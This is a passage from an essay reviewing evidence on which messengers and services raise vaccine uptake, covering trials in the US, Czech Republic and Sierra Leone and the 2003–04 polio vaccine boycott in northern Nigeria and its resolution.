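The speaker's identity ought to matter more where people do doubt the vaccine. Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, varied the speaker but kept the script almost identical. They recruited 2,893 Black and White American men who had no college degree and had not had that season's flu vaccine, and showed each a video of about 40 seconds recommending it. Black actors recorded the script twice, once in a white coat and stethoscope and once in a short-sleeved shirt.

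The comparison between coat and shirt involved 845 Black men. Those who saw the shirt rated the speaker about half a standard deviation less qualified and trustworthy on medical matters, but they were just as willing to take the flu vaccine and remembered more of the facts. On a 100-point scale, they rated their likelihood of taking a COVID-19 vaccine 8.8 points higher than did those who saw the "doctor", who averaged 43. At least two weeks later, they were 15 percentage points more likely to report that they or someone in their household had had a flu shot.

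That last figure is the only one about behaviour, and it is uncertain. Many of the men never answered the follow-up survey, and Alsan and Eichmeyer advise caution. They had also handed out coupons for free flu shots. Pharmacies recorded well under 1 percent as redeemed, but 15.5 percent of the men who answered said they had used theirs. The gap may exist because pharmacists billed insurers instead. It is also odd that a video about flu changed reported flu shots and COVID-19 intentions but not flu intentions. A poll of these men on whom they trusted about medicine would have favoured the man in the white coat, but the firmer result is that the speaker they trusted less was no less persuasive.

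In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the men may have seen the speaker in the shirt as less knowledgeable but more likely to share their interests. Lay speakers did best among men who had never had a flu vaccine. When all the speakers were presented as doctors, Black men rated a Black doctor higher than a White doctor, and they rated the message higher when a White doctor admitted that medicine had broken people's trust in the past. Neither using a Black doctor nor adding the admission measurably raised reported vaccination, and both raised intentions to get vaccinated mainly among men who had recently had a flu shot. Rabin and Kohler's review includes a similar experiment with 2,117 unvaccinated adults, in which hearing from an expert of their own race or ethnicity had no effect on intentions.

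Doctors as a group may have more influence than a single unfamiliar doctor, provided people know what they think. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors in February 2021 and found that 89 percent trusted the approved vaccines. Only 24 percent of the doctors they contacted replied, but 88 percent of Czech doctors later took the vaccine, which suggests the sample was fairly representative. In a representative sample of 2,101 adults, the most common guess was that half of doctors trusted the vaccines, and nearly nine in ten people guessed too low.

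The researchers then showed a random half of that sample three charts of the doctors' answers, and surveyed everyone for the next nine months. Two weeks later, the people who had seen the charts estimated the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines about five percentage points higher than the others did, so most of the error remained. Even so, from July, when any adult could get the vaccine, they were about four points more likely to have taken it (3.5 or 4.4, depending on which differences between the groups the analysis adjusts for). The gap was still present in November.

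Participants reported their own vaccinations, but the researchers checked these reports against a separate survey by another agency and against official certificates. Only two people reported a vaccination in the main survey and denied it in the other. The gain was concentrated among people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccine and people who had not at first intended to take it, though Bartoš and colleagues treat these breakdowns as tentative. The charts also corrected a false belief, so this is one of the few interventions here that clearly moved people towards calibrated trust.

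Other research on consensus messages is less encouraging. A 2015 American experiment, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, improved attitudes, but it measured only attitudes, in a small and unrepresentative online sample. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, which reports studies run in December 2021, found that people who perceive more agreement among scientists support vaccination more, but found no evidence that the perception causes the support. By then, anyone in a rich country who wanted the vaccine had been able to get it for months, whereas the Czech participants saw the charts before most of them were eligible. The timing may explain the difference in results, or a doctor's opinion may count for more than a scientist's. No trial has tested which explanation is right.

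Politicians are riskier messengers. In October 2021, when unvaccinated Americans were disproportionately Republican, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues spent just under $100,000 on YouTube advertisements showing Donald Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News (*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, 2023). The 27-second clip appeared 11.6 million times, to about 6 million people, in 1,014 counties chosen at random from a larger group with low uptake. The researchers compared official vaccination counts in those counties with counts in the rest of the group.

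The average county that got the advertisements recorded an estimated 103 more first doses, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each. The estimate has a standard error of 79, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 50 doses per county to a gain of about 250. Larsen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.097 from a one-tailed test, which tests only for a gain; the conventional two-tailed test would give about 0.19. When they measured vaccination as a share of residents and gave larger counties more weight, the result was no longer significant even by the looser one-tailed standard. Their best guess is that the campaign worked, and at that price it may have been worth running, but the result is not strong evidence that a Trump endorsement changes behaviour. The estimated gain was larger in the less heavily pro-Trump counties, which one would not expect if his most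 devoted supporters were following his lead.

The other experiments with politicians measured only intentions. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters either facts from an expert or Trump endorsing the vaccine. Compared with a control group, those who saw Trump were 85 percent more likely to say they intended to take it than to say they did not. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* reports an April 2021 trial on unvaccinated Americans that found only weak support for using Trump as a messenger and no clear advantage over others. The paper points out that earlier experiments had asked about a vaccine that did not yet exist. By April half of American adults had taken it, and the rest were harder to persuade.

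Endorsements can also make people less willing to get vaccinated. *Endorsements vs. information* (2025) reports that in October 2020, a Trump endorsement raised intentions to get vaccinated among Republicans and lowered them among Democrats. In April 2021, endorsements by Barack Obama and Joe Biden lowered intentions among unvaccinated people in both parties. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the remaining unvaccinated Democrats may have had weak party ties, or that people had come to see any endorsement as a bad sign about the vaccine. Information about how well the vaccines worked raised intentions by similar amounts across the parties.

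### Bringing the vaccine to the village

Trusted messengers do not help someone who cannot reach a clinic. In late 2021, the trip to the nearest COVID-19 vaccination centre took the average person in Sierra Leone three and a half hours each way and cost more than a week's wages. For *Last-mile delivery increases vaccine uptake in Sierra Leone* (2024), Meriggi, Voors and colleagues randomly chose 150 villages more than five miles from any clinic offering the vaccine, and sent mobile teams to 100 of them in March and April 2022.

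A team first met the village leaders, explained the visit and asked for their cooperation. That evening the leaders called a meeting where the team answered residents' questions. Nurses then arrived with the vaccine, often by motorbike or boat, and ran a clinic in the middle of the village from sunrise to sunset for two or three days.

The share of adults in these villages who had taken the vaccine rose from 9.5 percent before the visits to 30.2 percent afterwards. The 50 comparison villages started at 6.2 percent. The estimated effect was 26 percentage points, or 25 after adjusting for differences between the groups at the start. For those who consented, researchers checked answers against vaccination cards. People also came from neighbouring villages, and the average number vaccinated per site rose from about 9 to 55, at a cost of $33 per person vaccinated.

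Meriggi and colleagues compared the mobile teams' effect with those of 235 interventions from 144 randomised trials, such as information, reminders, incentives and community engagement. The mobile teams had a larger effect than 95 percent of the interventions, more than a third of which had no effect. Outreach that made vaccination available also had a large effect in a systematic review cited by Oyo-Ita and colleagues, roughly tripling the share of children who were fully vaccinated. Cash payments made little or no difference in that review.

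In the Sierra Leone trial, though, every village that got the clinic also got the meetings, so the trial cannot show what a clinic would have done without persuasion. The researchers randomly varied only one part of the persuasion, the home visits. In half of the 100 villages, mobilisers visited up to 20 randomly chosen homes for a private conversation. In the other half, they spoke to groups wherever people gathered, such as farmers in the fields or women collecting water.

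Households that received a visit were no more likely to take the vaccine than others in the same village. But uptake gains were larger in villages with home visits (29 points) than in villages with group conversations (23 points), a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.014). Both results could be right if people passed on what they had heard, since the average village had about 39 households and 20 visits would leave few people uninformed. So these results don't show that the conversations did nothing.

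Trust may have mattered earlier in the process. *The first year of COVID-19 vaccine roll-out in Africa* mentions reports that communities in Sierra Leone had little trust in mobile teams and that health services seldom used them. The teams in the trial asked permission first and held a public meeting, which may be why they fared better. The trial did not test this, because it had no villages where the teams skipped those steps.

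Sierra Leone has since used delivery close to home on a far larger scale. In November and December 2025 it offered the human papillomavirus vaccine, which prevents cervical cancer, to 868,294 girls aged 9 to 14. According to *Scaling Adolescent Immunity* (2026), the campaign recorded 100 percent coverage, vaccinating about two-thirds of the girls through schools and the rest through community outreach. The campaign had no comparison group, and the coverage figure depends on how accurately officials estimated the number of eligible girls. The campaign still shows that the approach can work at national scale, at least where most of the intended recipients are in school.

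### When a messenger makes a difference

The table compares the main results. Only some of the studies counted vaccinations, and the percentage-point effects are measured from very different baselines.

| Study | Messenger or service | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyo-Ita and colleagues | Trained village and religious leaders | Vaccination cards or parents' recall | No gain in children up to date; far fewer with no vaccines |
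| Banerjee and colleagues | Villagers good at relaying information | Nurses' records | 26 percent more measles vaccinations |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Trusted villagers | Nurses' records | No detectable gain on average |
| Bartoš and colleagues | Doctors' opinions, in charts | Reported vaccination, with checks | 3.5 to 4.4 points |
| Larsen and colleagues | Trump advertisement | County records | About half a point, possibly zero |
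| Meriggi and colleagues | Clinic in the village, after meetings | Reported vaccination, checked against cards | 26 points |
| Alsan and Eichmeyer | Lay speaker instead of "doctor" | Intention; reported flu shots, with many answers missing | 8.8 points on COVID-19 intention; 15 points on flu shots |
| Robertson and colleagues | Trump video | Intention only | Higher intention |
| *Endorsements vs. information* | Political endorsements | Intention only | Higher or lower, depending on date and party |

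Of the people who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated, a little over a quarter took the vaccine in Sierra Leone and 13 to 16 percent did in the Czech Republic. By this measure, the mobile clinics did about twice as well as the Czech charts, at far greater cost per person reached. The clinics' gain in percentage points was about six times as large, but that comparison is less fair because the clinics had more room to raise vaccination. Over 90 percent of adults in the Sierra Leone villages were unvaccinated to begin with, while 70 to 75 percent of the Czech control group took the vaccine without seeing any charts. Telling people something true about their doctors is cheap enough to be worth doing for a gain of a few points, as long as the vaccine is already within reach.

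What a messenger can add seems to depend on why people are unvaccinated. Czechs who thought doctors were evenly split on the vaccine were mistaken, and a survey of doctors could correct them. People in Haryana who accepted vaccines but never got round to the last one were better served by a reminder or a payment, and by a neighbour who spread the word. The vaccine was free and nearby in both places. In the remote villages of Sierra Leone, it was far away and expensive to reach, and an endorsement could not change that.

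Even when nurses brought the vaccine to a village and stayed for two or three days, about 70 percent of adults there still had not taken it. Some may have been away in the fields or indifferent to a disease they had seen little of, and others may have had doubts that a trusted person could have eased. Meriggi and colleagues expect hesitancy to matter more once access is no longer the problem, as it does among people who remain unvaccinated in rich countries.

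Timing may also matter. The Czech charts reached people in March 2021, when only 9 percent of the sample had been vaccinated and many had yet to face the decision. The evidence on timing is mixed for politicians' endorsements. Two experiments in April 2021 had weak or negative results, perhaps because the people still unvaccinated had already made up their minds, but the YouTube campaign six months later had a positive, though uncertain, estimated effect. Alsan and Eichmeyer's lay speakers did best with men who had never had a flu vaccine, a group one might expect to be hardest to persuade, but that result rests mostly on stated intentions. The Czech trial is the only one here with solid measures of both intention and behaviour. Its charts raised intentions by about three points and vaccination by about four, so intentions were a fair guide there, but one such case is not enough to take the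 intention-only results at face value.

Local leaders may have more power to prevent vaccination than to promote it. In 2 of the 100 Sierra Leone villages, the authorities refused to let the team work or talked residents out of taking the vaccine, and the vaccination rate did not rise at all. Two villages are weak evidence, but in them opposition from a handful of people was enough to keep free doorstep delivery from raising vaccination. In Cross River, by contrast, 18 months of work with willing leaders did not get more children up to date on their vaccines at clinics that mostly vaccinated once a month.

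## How leaders stopped polio vaccination and how it resumed

In 2003 and 2004, leaders in northern Nigeria blocked vaccination on a far larger scale than in the two Sierra Leone villages. They kept polio vaccine from millions of children after prominent Muslims said that Western governments had laced it with drugs to sterilise girls. The polio virus can paralyse a child for life, usually in the legs. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership of United Nations agencies, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Rotary International and national governments, had been trying to wipe it out since 1988. Its vaccinators went from house to house giving children oral drops, and cases worldwide had fallen from over 350,000 that year to just under 500 in 2001. Nigeria was one of the last countries where the virus still spread.

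### Why people in Kano believed the rumours

The accusation was false, but many people in Kano, the northern state that held out longest, had reasons to distrust the institutions that denied it. The best-known reason is a 1996 drug trial, in which the American company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic called Trovan on children in Kano during a meningitis epidemic. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) reports that half of the 200 children received Trovan and half received the standard drug. Five of the children on Trovan died, and so did six of those on the standard drug, so the deaths do not suggest that Trovan was more dangerous.

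The main complaint was about consent. According to *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, families said nobody had told them that their children were in a trial, or that the same hospital offered effective treatment for free. A Nigerian government panel concluded that Pfizer had run an illegal trial of an unregistered drug. Pfizer denied putting any patient's health at risk. In 2009 it settled one of the lawsuits with Kano state for $75 million, according to *Controversial Ebola vaccine trials in Ghana*.

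The Trovan affair gave parents some evidence about the people vouching for polio drops, though not about whether the drops were safe. The boycott's best-known advocate said that the federal health ministry and UN agencies, which were now recommending the polio vaccine, had approved the Trovan trial. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, such an approval lowers the probability that the speaker shares the listener's interests. Parents could reasonably infer that much, but testing a drug without proper consent is very different from secretly sterilising a population. A parent with calibrated trust would have wanted someone else to check the vaccine before she concluded that it was poisonous. Ghinai, Willott and colleagues (2013) note in *Listening to the rumours* that a court case against Pfizer put the story back in the news in April 2003, three months before the boycott.

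Health services also gave people little reason for confidence. In 2003, 8 percent of people in the north used modern health care, down from 18 percent in 1990, while in the south the share had risen from 50 to 64 percent. Four percent of northern children received a full course of routine vaccines. Yet vaccinators kept coming to the door with free polio drops. A *Baltimore Sun* journalist whom Jegede quotes compared this to a stranger going door to door in America handing out $100 bills. Seventy percent of parents in Kano believed the drops protected against all childhood diseases, including malaria, and they lost confidence when their children fell ill anyway. Some Nigerians also remembered that the government had set a limit of four children per woman in the 1980s and suspected that vaccination served the same purpose.

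Politics made matters worse. In April 2003 President Olusegun Obasanjo, a born-again Christian from the south, won re-election against Muhammadu Buhari, a Muslim from the north, who challenged the result in the Supreme Court. A year earlier, Obasanjo's government had called the northern states' use of sharia law unconstitutional. Kano had just elected Ibrahim Shekarau, from Buhari's party, as governor. The United States had invaded Iraq in March, and many northerners saw the war as an attack on Muslims.

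### From a memo to state bans

On 21 July 2003, at a meeting of Jama'atu Nasril Islam, an umbrella group of northern Muslim organisations, one of the emirs, the region's traditional rulers, presented a memo describing his people's fears that the polio campaign was meant to depopulate Muslim countries. Some of the more senior emirs tried to dismiss the memo. Datti Ahmed, a physician in Kano who led the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, then told reporters that his council had reason to suspect that the vaccine contained HIV and anti-fertility drugs. *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria* (Kaufmann and Feldbaum, 2009) takes this account from a northern newspaper, which traced the formal suspension of vaccination to that meeting.

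Ahmed was well placed to persuade people because, as a doctor, he seemed to know about vaccines and, as a defender of sharia, he seemed to be on his listeners' side. Neither role meant that he had examined the vaccine. Yahya (2006), in *Polio Vaccines*, reports that Ahmed said his suspicions came from documents, including some from the internet.

Nigeria's states run primary health care, including vaccination, so a governor can halt a federal campaign. Kano did so in August, and Kaduna and Zamfara had followed by October.

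It is unclear how much leaders shaped public opinion and how much they followed it. John Campbell, the American ambassador at the time, told Kaufmann and Feldbaum that leaders could not control the popular fear and gave in to it somewhat reluctantly. Someone who had worked closely with the polio programme told them that most people were sincerely worried, but that the leaders' encouragement was political. Ghinai and colleagues put more weight on individuals, especially Ahmed, and point out that Shekarau owed his election partly to the Sharia council's support. The emir's memo shows that the rumour was circulating before Ahmed took it up. Still, it took a governor's order to stop the vaccinators, and that order also affected families who did not believe the rumour.

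Early in 2004 Shekarau defended the ban as the lesser of two evils, saying it was better to sacrifice two, three or even ten children to polio than to let hundreds of thousands of girls, or possibly millions, become infertile. This reasoning is not foolish. If the ban caused only ten cases of polio, a contaminated vaccine would make 100,000 girls infertile, and each case counted as an equal harm, the ban would be worthwhile at any chance of contamination above one in 10,000. Few laboratory reports could convince a suspicious person that the chance was lower than that. Shekarau's larger mistake was underestimating the harm from polio, since Kano had 89 cases in 2003 alone and the virus was already spreading to other countries.

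### Laboratories that nobody agreed on

To try to settle the question, the federal government set up a technical committee on 29 October 2003 and sent vaccine samples to laboratories abroad for testing. Ahmed welcomed testing in principle but objected that the government had turned to interested parties such as UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which had been bringing the vaccine into Nigeria. When the committee called the vaccine safe, the Sharia council rejected the report because the Muslim community lacked proper representation. The government then formed a second committee with members of Jama'atu Nasril Islam, but the council asked for its own nominees instead.

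Asking for an independent check was reasonable. But in February 2004, while a delegation was abroad watching tests in South Africa, India and Indonesia, the council's secretary, Nafiu Baba-Ahmed, said the council would not accept the result, whatever it was. After that, the council's verdict was no better as evidence than that of the Dutch elders whose doctrine had already decided the question.

The critics also had laboratory results. Haruna Kaita, a dean of pharmaceutical sciences who had chaired a team testing the vaccine in India, announced that he had found traces of oestrogen, a female sex hormone, which he said could cause infertility. The eradication initiative attributed the finding to slight impurities in the water used for the test, and said the hormone would be harmless even at the levels Kaita reported. Federal experts who toured the north in January had described the level of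 anti-fertility agents as insignificant. By then the public argument was about how much hormone was in the drops and whether it mattered, which is harder for a lay person to follow than a plain denial. An official who says the amount is too small to matter may be telling the truth and still seem to confirm the rumour.

As of 24 February, the government had still not released the results of the foreign tests and would not explain the delay, which added to the suspicion, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Two more Nigerian states boycott polio campaign* (2004). The government published the findings in March and declared the vaccine safe, but Kano reaffirmed its ban a day later, The Independent reported.

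Kaita complained years later that the polio authorities had refused to engage with northern scientists and had treated a scientific question as a religious or political one. He was wrong about the vaccine, but Ghinai and colleagues accept that northern researchers did not feel listened to, and think this delayed the settlement. If the two sides had agreed beforehand on who would test the vaccine, by what method, and how much hormone would count as harmful, either would have found it harder to dismiss the result.

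### How many states, and at what cost

Accounts of the boycott disagree about how many states took part. Jegede counts three, as do Kaufmann and Feldbaum, while Yahya counts four and Ghinai and colleagues count five. Most of the disagreement arises because the counts cover different periods. The states joined and left at different times, as the CDC recorded in *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* and journalists reported in February 2004.

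| State | Stopped vaccinating | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Kano | August 2003 | 31 July 2004 |
| Kaduna | By October 2003 | February 2004 |
| Zamfara | By October 2003 | March 2004 |
| Niger | February 2004, in part | March 2004 |
| Bauchi | February 2004, by press reports | March 2004 |

Three Nigerian states had stopped polio vaccination by the autumn of 2003. Two more said in February 2004 that they were joining, just as Kaduna was leaving, so five states boycotted in total but never more than four at once. A UN news report from that week, which the Danish site Globalnyt reposted as *Nigeria*, lists four boycotting states. *West African Polio Campaign Inoculates 60 Million Children* (Porter, 2004) cites the World Health Organization (WHO) for only two, which matches the CDC's record that only Kano and Zamfara skipped the February round. Bauchi's health commissioner would neither confirm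 nor deny that his state had stopped.

Kaufmann and Feldbaum say that the virus spread to 20 countries and that controlling the outbreaks cost more than $500 million. For comparison, the initiative had spent about $3 billion in its first 15 years. Earlier counts of affected countries were lower. The CDC had counted eight by March 2004, and UN News (2004) reported ten by August. In 2005 the virus reached Yemen, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia. Distrust also spread to other vaccines. An American embassy cable of April 2004, which Scoop published as *Nigeria* (2004), mentions that people in many parts of Kano were refusing a meningitis vaccine during a new meningitis outbreak.

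The boycott was only part of the cause. One strain of polio broke out in Kano in March 2003 and another in May, months before the August ban. The campaigns had also been missing many children for years. In 12 of the 13 Nigerian states where polio was endemic, fewer than 60 percent of the young children whose paralysis turned out not to be polio had received at least three doses of the vaccine. The ban then stopped the most obvious way of containing the virus. National cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 355 in 2003, and reached 1,143 in 2006, two years after the ban ended.

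### The Kenyan bishops' boycott

In 2015 Kenya's Catholic bishops made a similar accusation but failed to stop a polio vaccination campaign. The year before, they had said that a tetanus vaccine for women contained a pregnancy hormone that would cause infertility. An association of Catholic doctors, which normally supported vaccination, said that six samples had tested positive for the hormone. The government denied the claim, an independent committee tested the vaccine, and the dispute died down. The bishops then demanded tests of the polio vaccine. The government postponed the campaign and agreed to test, but the two sides could not agree on how to do it, and the bishops told Catholics to boycott the vaccination round of 1 to 5 August.

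Njeru, Ajack and colleagues (2016), in *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage*, report a survey of 90,157 children in the 32 counties that took part. Assessors counted children as vaccinated only if they had the vaccinators' ink mark on a finger. Coverage was 93 percent, down from 94 percent in the previous campaign, in November 2014. Catholics made up 31 percent of the parents who stated their religion, so coverage would have fallen far below 93 percent if even half of them had obeyed the bishops.

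The earlier figure covers all 47 of Kenya's counties, but this makes little difference. In the county table, coverage in the same 32 counties was 94.4 percent in November and 93.4 percent in August. The drop comes from one county, Narok, where coverage fell from 98 to 77 percent. Without Narok, coverage was 94.3 percent before the bishops' call and 94.4 percent after it. Njeru and colleagues found no relation between a county's Catholic share and its change in coverage, and most of the missed children across the country had been out or had not been visited.

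The bishops had some effect. The share of missed children whose parents had refused vaccination rose from 6 percent in November to 12 percent in August, or from roughly 3 in 1,000 of all children to 8 in 1,000. In a campaign aimed at six million children, the difference would be around 27,000. The increase probably would not matter much if these children were scattered across the country, but it could if they lived close together, because the virus can keep circulating in a small group of unvaccinated children. The survey did not show where they lived.

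Njeru and colleagues attribute the contrast with Nigeria to the two countries' histories. Northern Nigerians made little use of modern health care, remembered Trovan and the four-child policy, and had just lost a bitter election, whereas Kenya had only the tetanus dispute. This is plausible, but it leaves out the most obvious difference. In Kano the state government stopped the vaccinators, so children would have missed the drops even if every parent had wanted them. In Kenya the government sent vaccinators out, and the bishops could only ask parents to refuse. A fairer comparison with Kenya would be the northern Nigerian states that kept vaccinating, but the evidence from them is thin and mixed. Yahya found that many families in those states were unreceptive and even threatening towards health workers, while government officials in the Globalnyt report said that most parents were readily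 bringing their children.

Kenya's boycott lasted for one five-day campaign, and the bishops' call addressed a minority of the country, while Kano's boycott lasted almost a year in a mainly Muslim state. Njeru and colleagues did not ask parents why they had ignored the bishops or record what the government did to counter the call. Several of the researchers worked for the health ministry, which had an interest in showing that the boycott had failed, although hired outside assessors collected the data.

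The two cases differ in at least half a dozen ways, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. In Kenya, senior religious leaders endorsed an infertility rumour and doctors presented laboratory results to support it, yet nearly all parents had their children vaccinated. A religious leader's word was therefore not enough on its own to stop vaccination. The bishops did not call for a boycott of the campaigns that September and December, after tests had indicated that the vaccine was safe. In Kano, control of the vaccinators was probably decisive, at least while the ban lasted, but history may explain why a governor could impose a ban and remain popular.

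### How Kano came back

By March 2004 only Kano was still refusing polio vaccination. It took another four months to bring the state back, during which people tried many things at once. Kaufmann and Feldbaum interviewed 13 people involved and concluded that it is hard to know exactly why the governor gave in.

The UN sent Ibrahim Gambari, a Nigerian diplomat, early in 2004. It does not normally send people to negotiate in their own countries, but Gambari's father was a northern Muslim emir and his mother was a southerner, and Obasanjo admitted that Gambari could go where he could not. Gambari met the emirs, former presidents and Governor Shekarau, and spent four hours in heated debate with Datti Ahmed. He asked both Ahmed and Shekarau to suppose they were wrong and consider what they would be doing to their people. This reversed Shekarau's own lesser-evil argument. Gambari thought he had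 created some doubt, but neither man changed course at the time.

Other Muslim countries gave northern Nigerians better evidence that the vaccine was safe. In October 2003 the Organization of the Islamic Conference, in which all but five of the 57 member states were already free of polio, called for faster work against the disease. Islamic scholars issued fatwas, or religious rulings, in favour of vaccination. In March 2004 Yusuf al-Qaradawi, a prominent scholar, said that the same vaccine had worked in more than 50 Muslim countries and that the Kano scholars were distorting the image of Islam. A parent in Kano had little reason to think that these governments wanted fewer Muslims. She could also judge their record without a laboratory, because generations of children in those countries had taken the drops and grown up to have families. Yusuf Bala Usman, a lecturer at a northern university,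 suggested a similar check in Nigeria, on the fertility of people vaccinated since 1964.

This probably helped outside Kano. Zamfara, Niger and Bauchi resumed after assurances from Obasanjo and Muslim leaders, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Nigerian state to lift ban on polio vaccine* (2004). The Sultan of Sokoto, the most senior traditional and spiritual leader in the north, accepted the federal report in March and led vaccination drives himself. But Niger's government had said only that it was waiting for the investigation to finish, so publishing the report may have been enough there. Kano's government held out for months despite the Islamic Conference's resolution and the fatwas, although one polio official thought they allowed politicians to treat the matter as political and make a deal.

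Travel rules put more direct pressure on the governor. In 2004 the WHO was considering whether to recommend vaccination for travellers from infected areas, and its representative in Nigeria made sure Shekarau knew that people from Kano might need the drops before they could fly to Mecca for the annual pilgrimage, the Hajj. The timing suggests that only the prospect of a rule can have influenced his decision to resume vaccination. On 30 June the WHO announced that it was consulting experts about such measures and, in the same statement, that Kano intended to resume. It published the recommendations on 6 August, after Kano's campaign had begun, and the Hajj they were meant for came in January 2005. The rule may have had more effect later, on families' attitudes. *Eradicating polio in Pakistan* credits Saudi Arabia's enforcement with helping to dispel the suspicion that the campaign aimed to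 sterilise Muslims, since the guardians of Mecca would be very unlikely to require a vaccine that did so.

Other measures mainly let the governor change his mind without admitting a mistake. David Heymann, the WHO's envoy on polio, suggested that a panel of paediatricians could recommend a restart. Kano set up a nine-man committee under Professor Sadiq Wali, which reviewed existing test reports from South Africa, Indonesia and Nigeria and found the traces of hormone far too small to do harm. It also pointed out that the human body produces the same hormones. This explanation was more useful than calling the traces "insignificant" because it gave people a reason. But the committee relied on results that were already available, and its chairman was explaining them to the press a month after the governor had signalled that he would resume vaccination.

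The choice of vaccine was a clever but misleading part of the settlement. In April Kano's deputy governor told American diplomats that the state would resume vaccination if its own delegation could visit Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country, and satisfy itself that the vaccine made there was clean. The delegation approved an Indonesian company, Biopharma, and Kano could say that it was switching to a safer vaccine. But Biopharma already supplied the initiative, and Nigeria had used Indonesian vaccine for years before the boycott. Yahya reports that Kano learned this only after its team had endorsed the company.

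On the trip, people whom the state trusted saw how the company made the vaccine, which gave Kano's officials a sound reason to believe it was safe. Once they knew that Nigeria had used it before, they also had reason to think that the earlier drops had been safe. But parents who heard that their government had found a clean vaccine would naturally conclude that the old one was dirty and that they had been right to refuse it. The settlement may have got the drops to children sooner, although it left the accusation against the earlier vaccine unanswered.

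On the eve of the campaign, the Mail & Guardian's *War on polio back on track in Nigeria* (2004) reported that Shekarau had travelled to a village 80 kilometres from the city of Kano to give the drops to his own two-month-old daughter in public. A few months earlier he had said the vaccine might make girls infertile. Giving her the drops was his one strong signal, close to the visible sacrifice in Lupia and McCubbins's model, because a father who still believed the rumour would not have done it. But it came at the end, so it cannot explain why he changed his mind.

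Some of the people Kaufmann and Feldbaum interviewed suspected a private deal within Nigerian politics. Others thought a deal would have leaked, or that the boycott had stopped being useful to the governor. Most of the people they quote took part in the diplomacy and may overrate it. The Sharia council never accepted the vaccine. Baba-Ahmed told Yahya in July 2005 that outsiders had pressured the Muslim states into cooperating. As the campaign restarted, Muhammad Bn Uthman, an imam who had preached against the drops, said he knew of no cleric who supported them.

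### Clerics and film shows in northern Nigeria

Lifting the ban allowed vaccinators back into Kano, but they still had to persuade families to accept the vaccine. The eradication effort in the north sought help from the kind of people who had spread the rumour. In 2008 officials tested roadside film shows, called Majigi, in Gezawa, a part of Kano state with very low uptake. They asked imams to help, approaching them through the traditional rulers.

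Over the next six months, the number of children vaccinated in Gezawa grew by an average of 1,047 a month, an increase of about 310 percent. The number of children who had never had a dose fell by 29 percent, but the monthly decline could be due to chance (p = 0.35). Many of the extra doses may therefore have gone to children whose families already accepted some vaccination. In the Cross River trial, by contrast, far fewer children were left entirely unvaccinated, but there was no gain in those who were up to date.

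A similar pilot in neighbouring Jigawa state measured only parents' knowledge, not how many went on to vaccinate. In December 2010, Yusufari, Doctor and colleagues showed a film to 561 parents and questioned 96 of them (*Making Pictures Speak Louder than Voice*). Half gave correct answers on polio vaccination before the film and 89 percent did afterwards. An increase is to be expected among people who have just watched a film about vaccination.

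*From Intense Rejection to Advocacy* (Nasir, Aliyu and colleagues, 2014) describes the larger effort, which was to recruit clerics. In 2009 the Sultan of Sokoto launched a committee of traditional leaders, and the following year a team made up mostly of Muslim scientists began working with it in 85 high-risk districts across 12 states. A group of prominent imams from different sects recruited other imams, concentrating on those who preach at Friday prayers. When an imam refused, the local traditional ruler approached him. Some imams attended the training out of curiosity, and others to prove the trainers wrong.

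The training ran for ten weekly sessions. The imams studied religious rulings on vaccination, watched a simulation of how the virus spreads, and saw filmed interviews with survivors. They received 13 ready-made sermons, which they could rewrite for their own congregations, and each agreed to pass the message to at least five imams who led daily prayers. Most were receptive by the end, and some were disappointed that nobody had come to them sooner.

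Nasir and colleagues report that Nigeria's wild polio cases fell from 384 in 2009 to 21 in 2010, then rose to 62 in 2011 and 122 in 2012, and stood at 49 by the end of October 2013. It is hard to credit the imams' training with the steep fall, because the team formed only in 2010, when cases were already down by 95 percent. The film shows and the traditional leaders' committee came earlier and may have contributed. Stronger political support may have contributed too, though Nasir and colleagues, four of whom had served on the team, say its effect is hard to measure separately. They suggest that the rise in 2012 may have followed the killing of vaccinators in Kano, but that attack took place in February 2013.

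Their most direct result is from Sokoto state, where in June and July 2013 a coalition of clerics, doctors, polio survivors and others visited 3,256 households that had refused the vaccine, and more than 7,825 children received it. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have accepted another visit from ordinary vaccinators. But because these families had already refused, the figure is more informative than a count of all children vaccinated. Later totals are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on how many Qur'anic schoolteachers took part. The Communication Initiative, summarising a study of work in very high-risk districts, reports that 71,266 children were vaccinated through these teachers in November 2013 and 156,302 in May 2014, with a decline by November 2014.

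The clerics seem to have changed their minds. Abubakar, Bertozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Religious leaders' perspectives on childhood immunization in Bauchi State, Nigeria*, interviewed 22 religious leaders, all but one of them Muslim, in a state that had joined the boycott. Most said vaccination was compatible with their faith, and several had once opposed it because they had heard it was meant to reduce births. The interviewees came from a state health agency's list, which may have left out the most hostile leaders. Those interviewed still heard the fertility rumour in their communities. Some people also asked why free medicine came to the homes of healthy children while hospitals had no drugs, much as people in Kano had in 2003.

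Despite this support, only 22.5 percent of children aged 12 to 23 months in Bauchi had received all their routine vaccines in a 2024 survey, slightly above the national 19.8 percent. Even after the clerics changed their minds, the word "polio" remained so sensitive in northern Nigeria that the CORE Group Polio Project, which had worked on the disease in several countries, replaced it with "Partners" in its name there, according to *The CORE Group Partners Project in North East Nigeria*.

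### Door-to-door mobilisers in Uttar Pradesh

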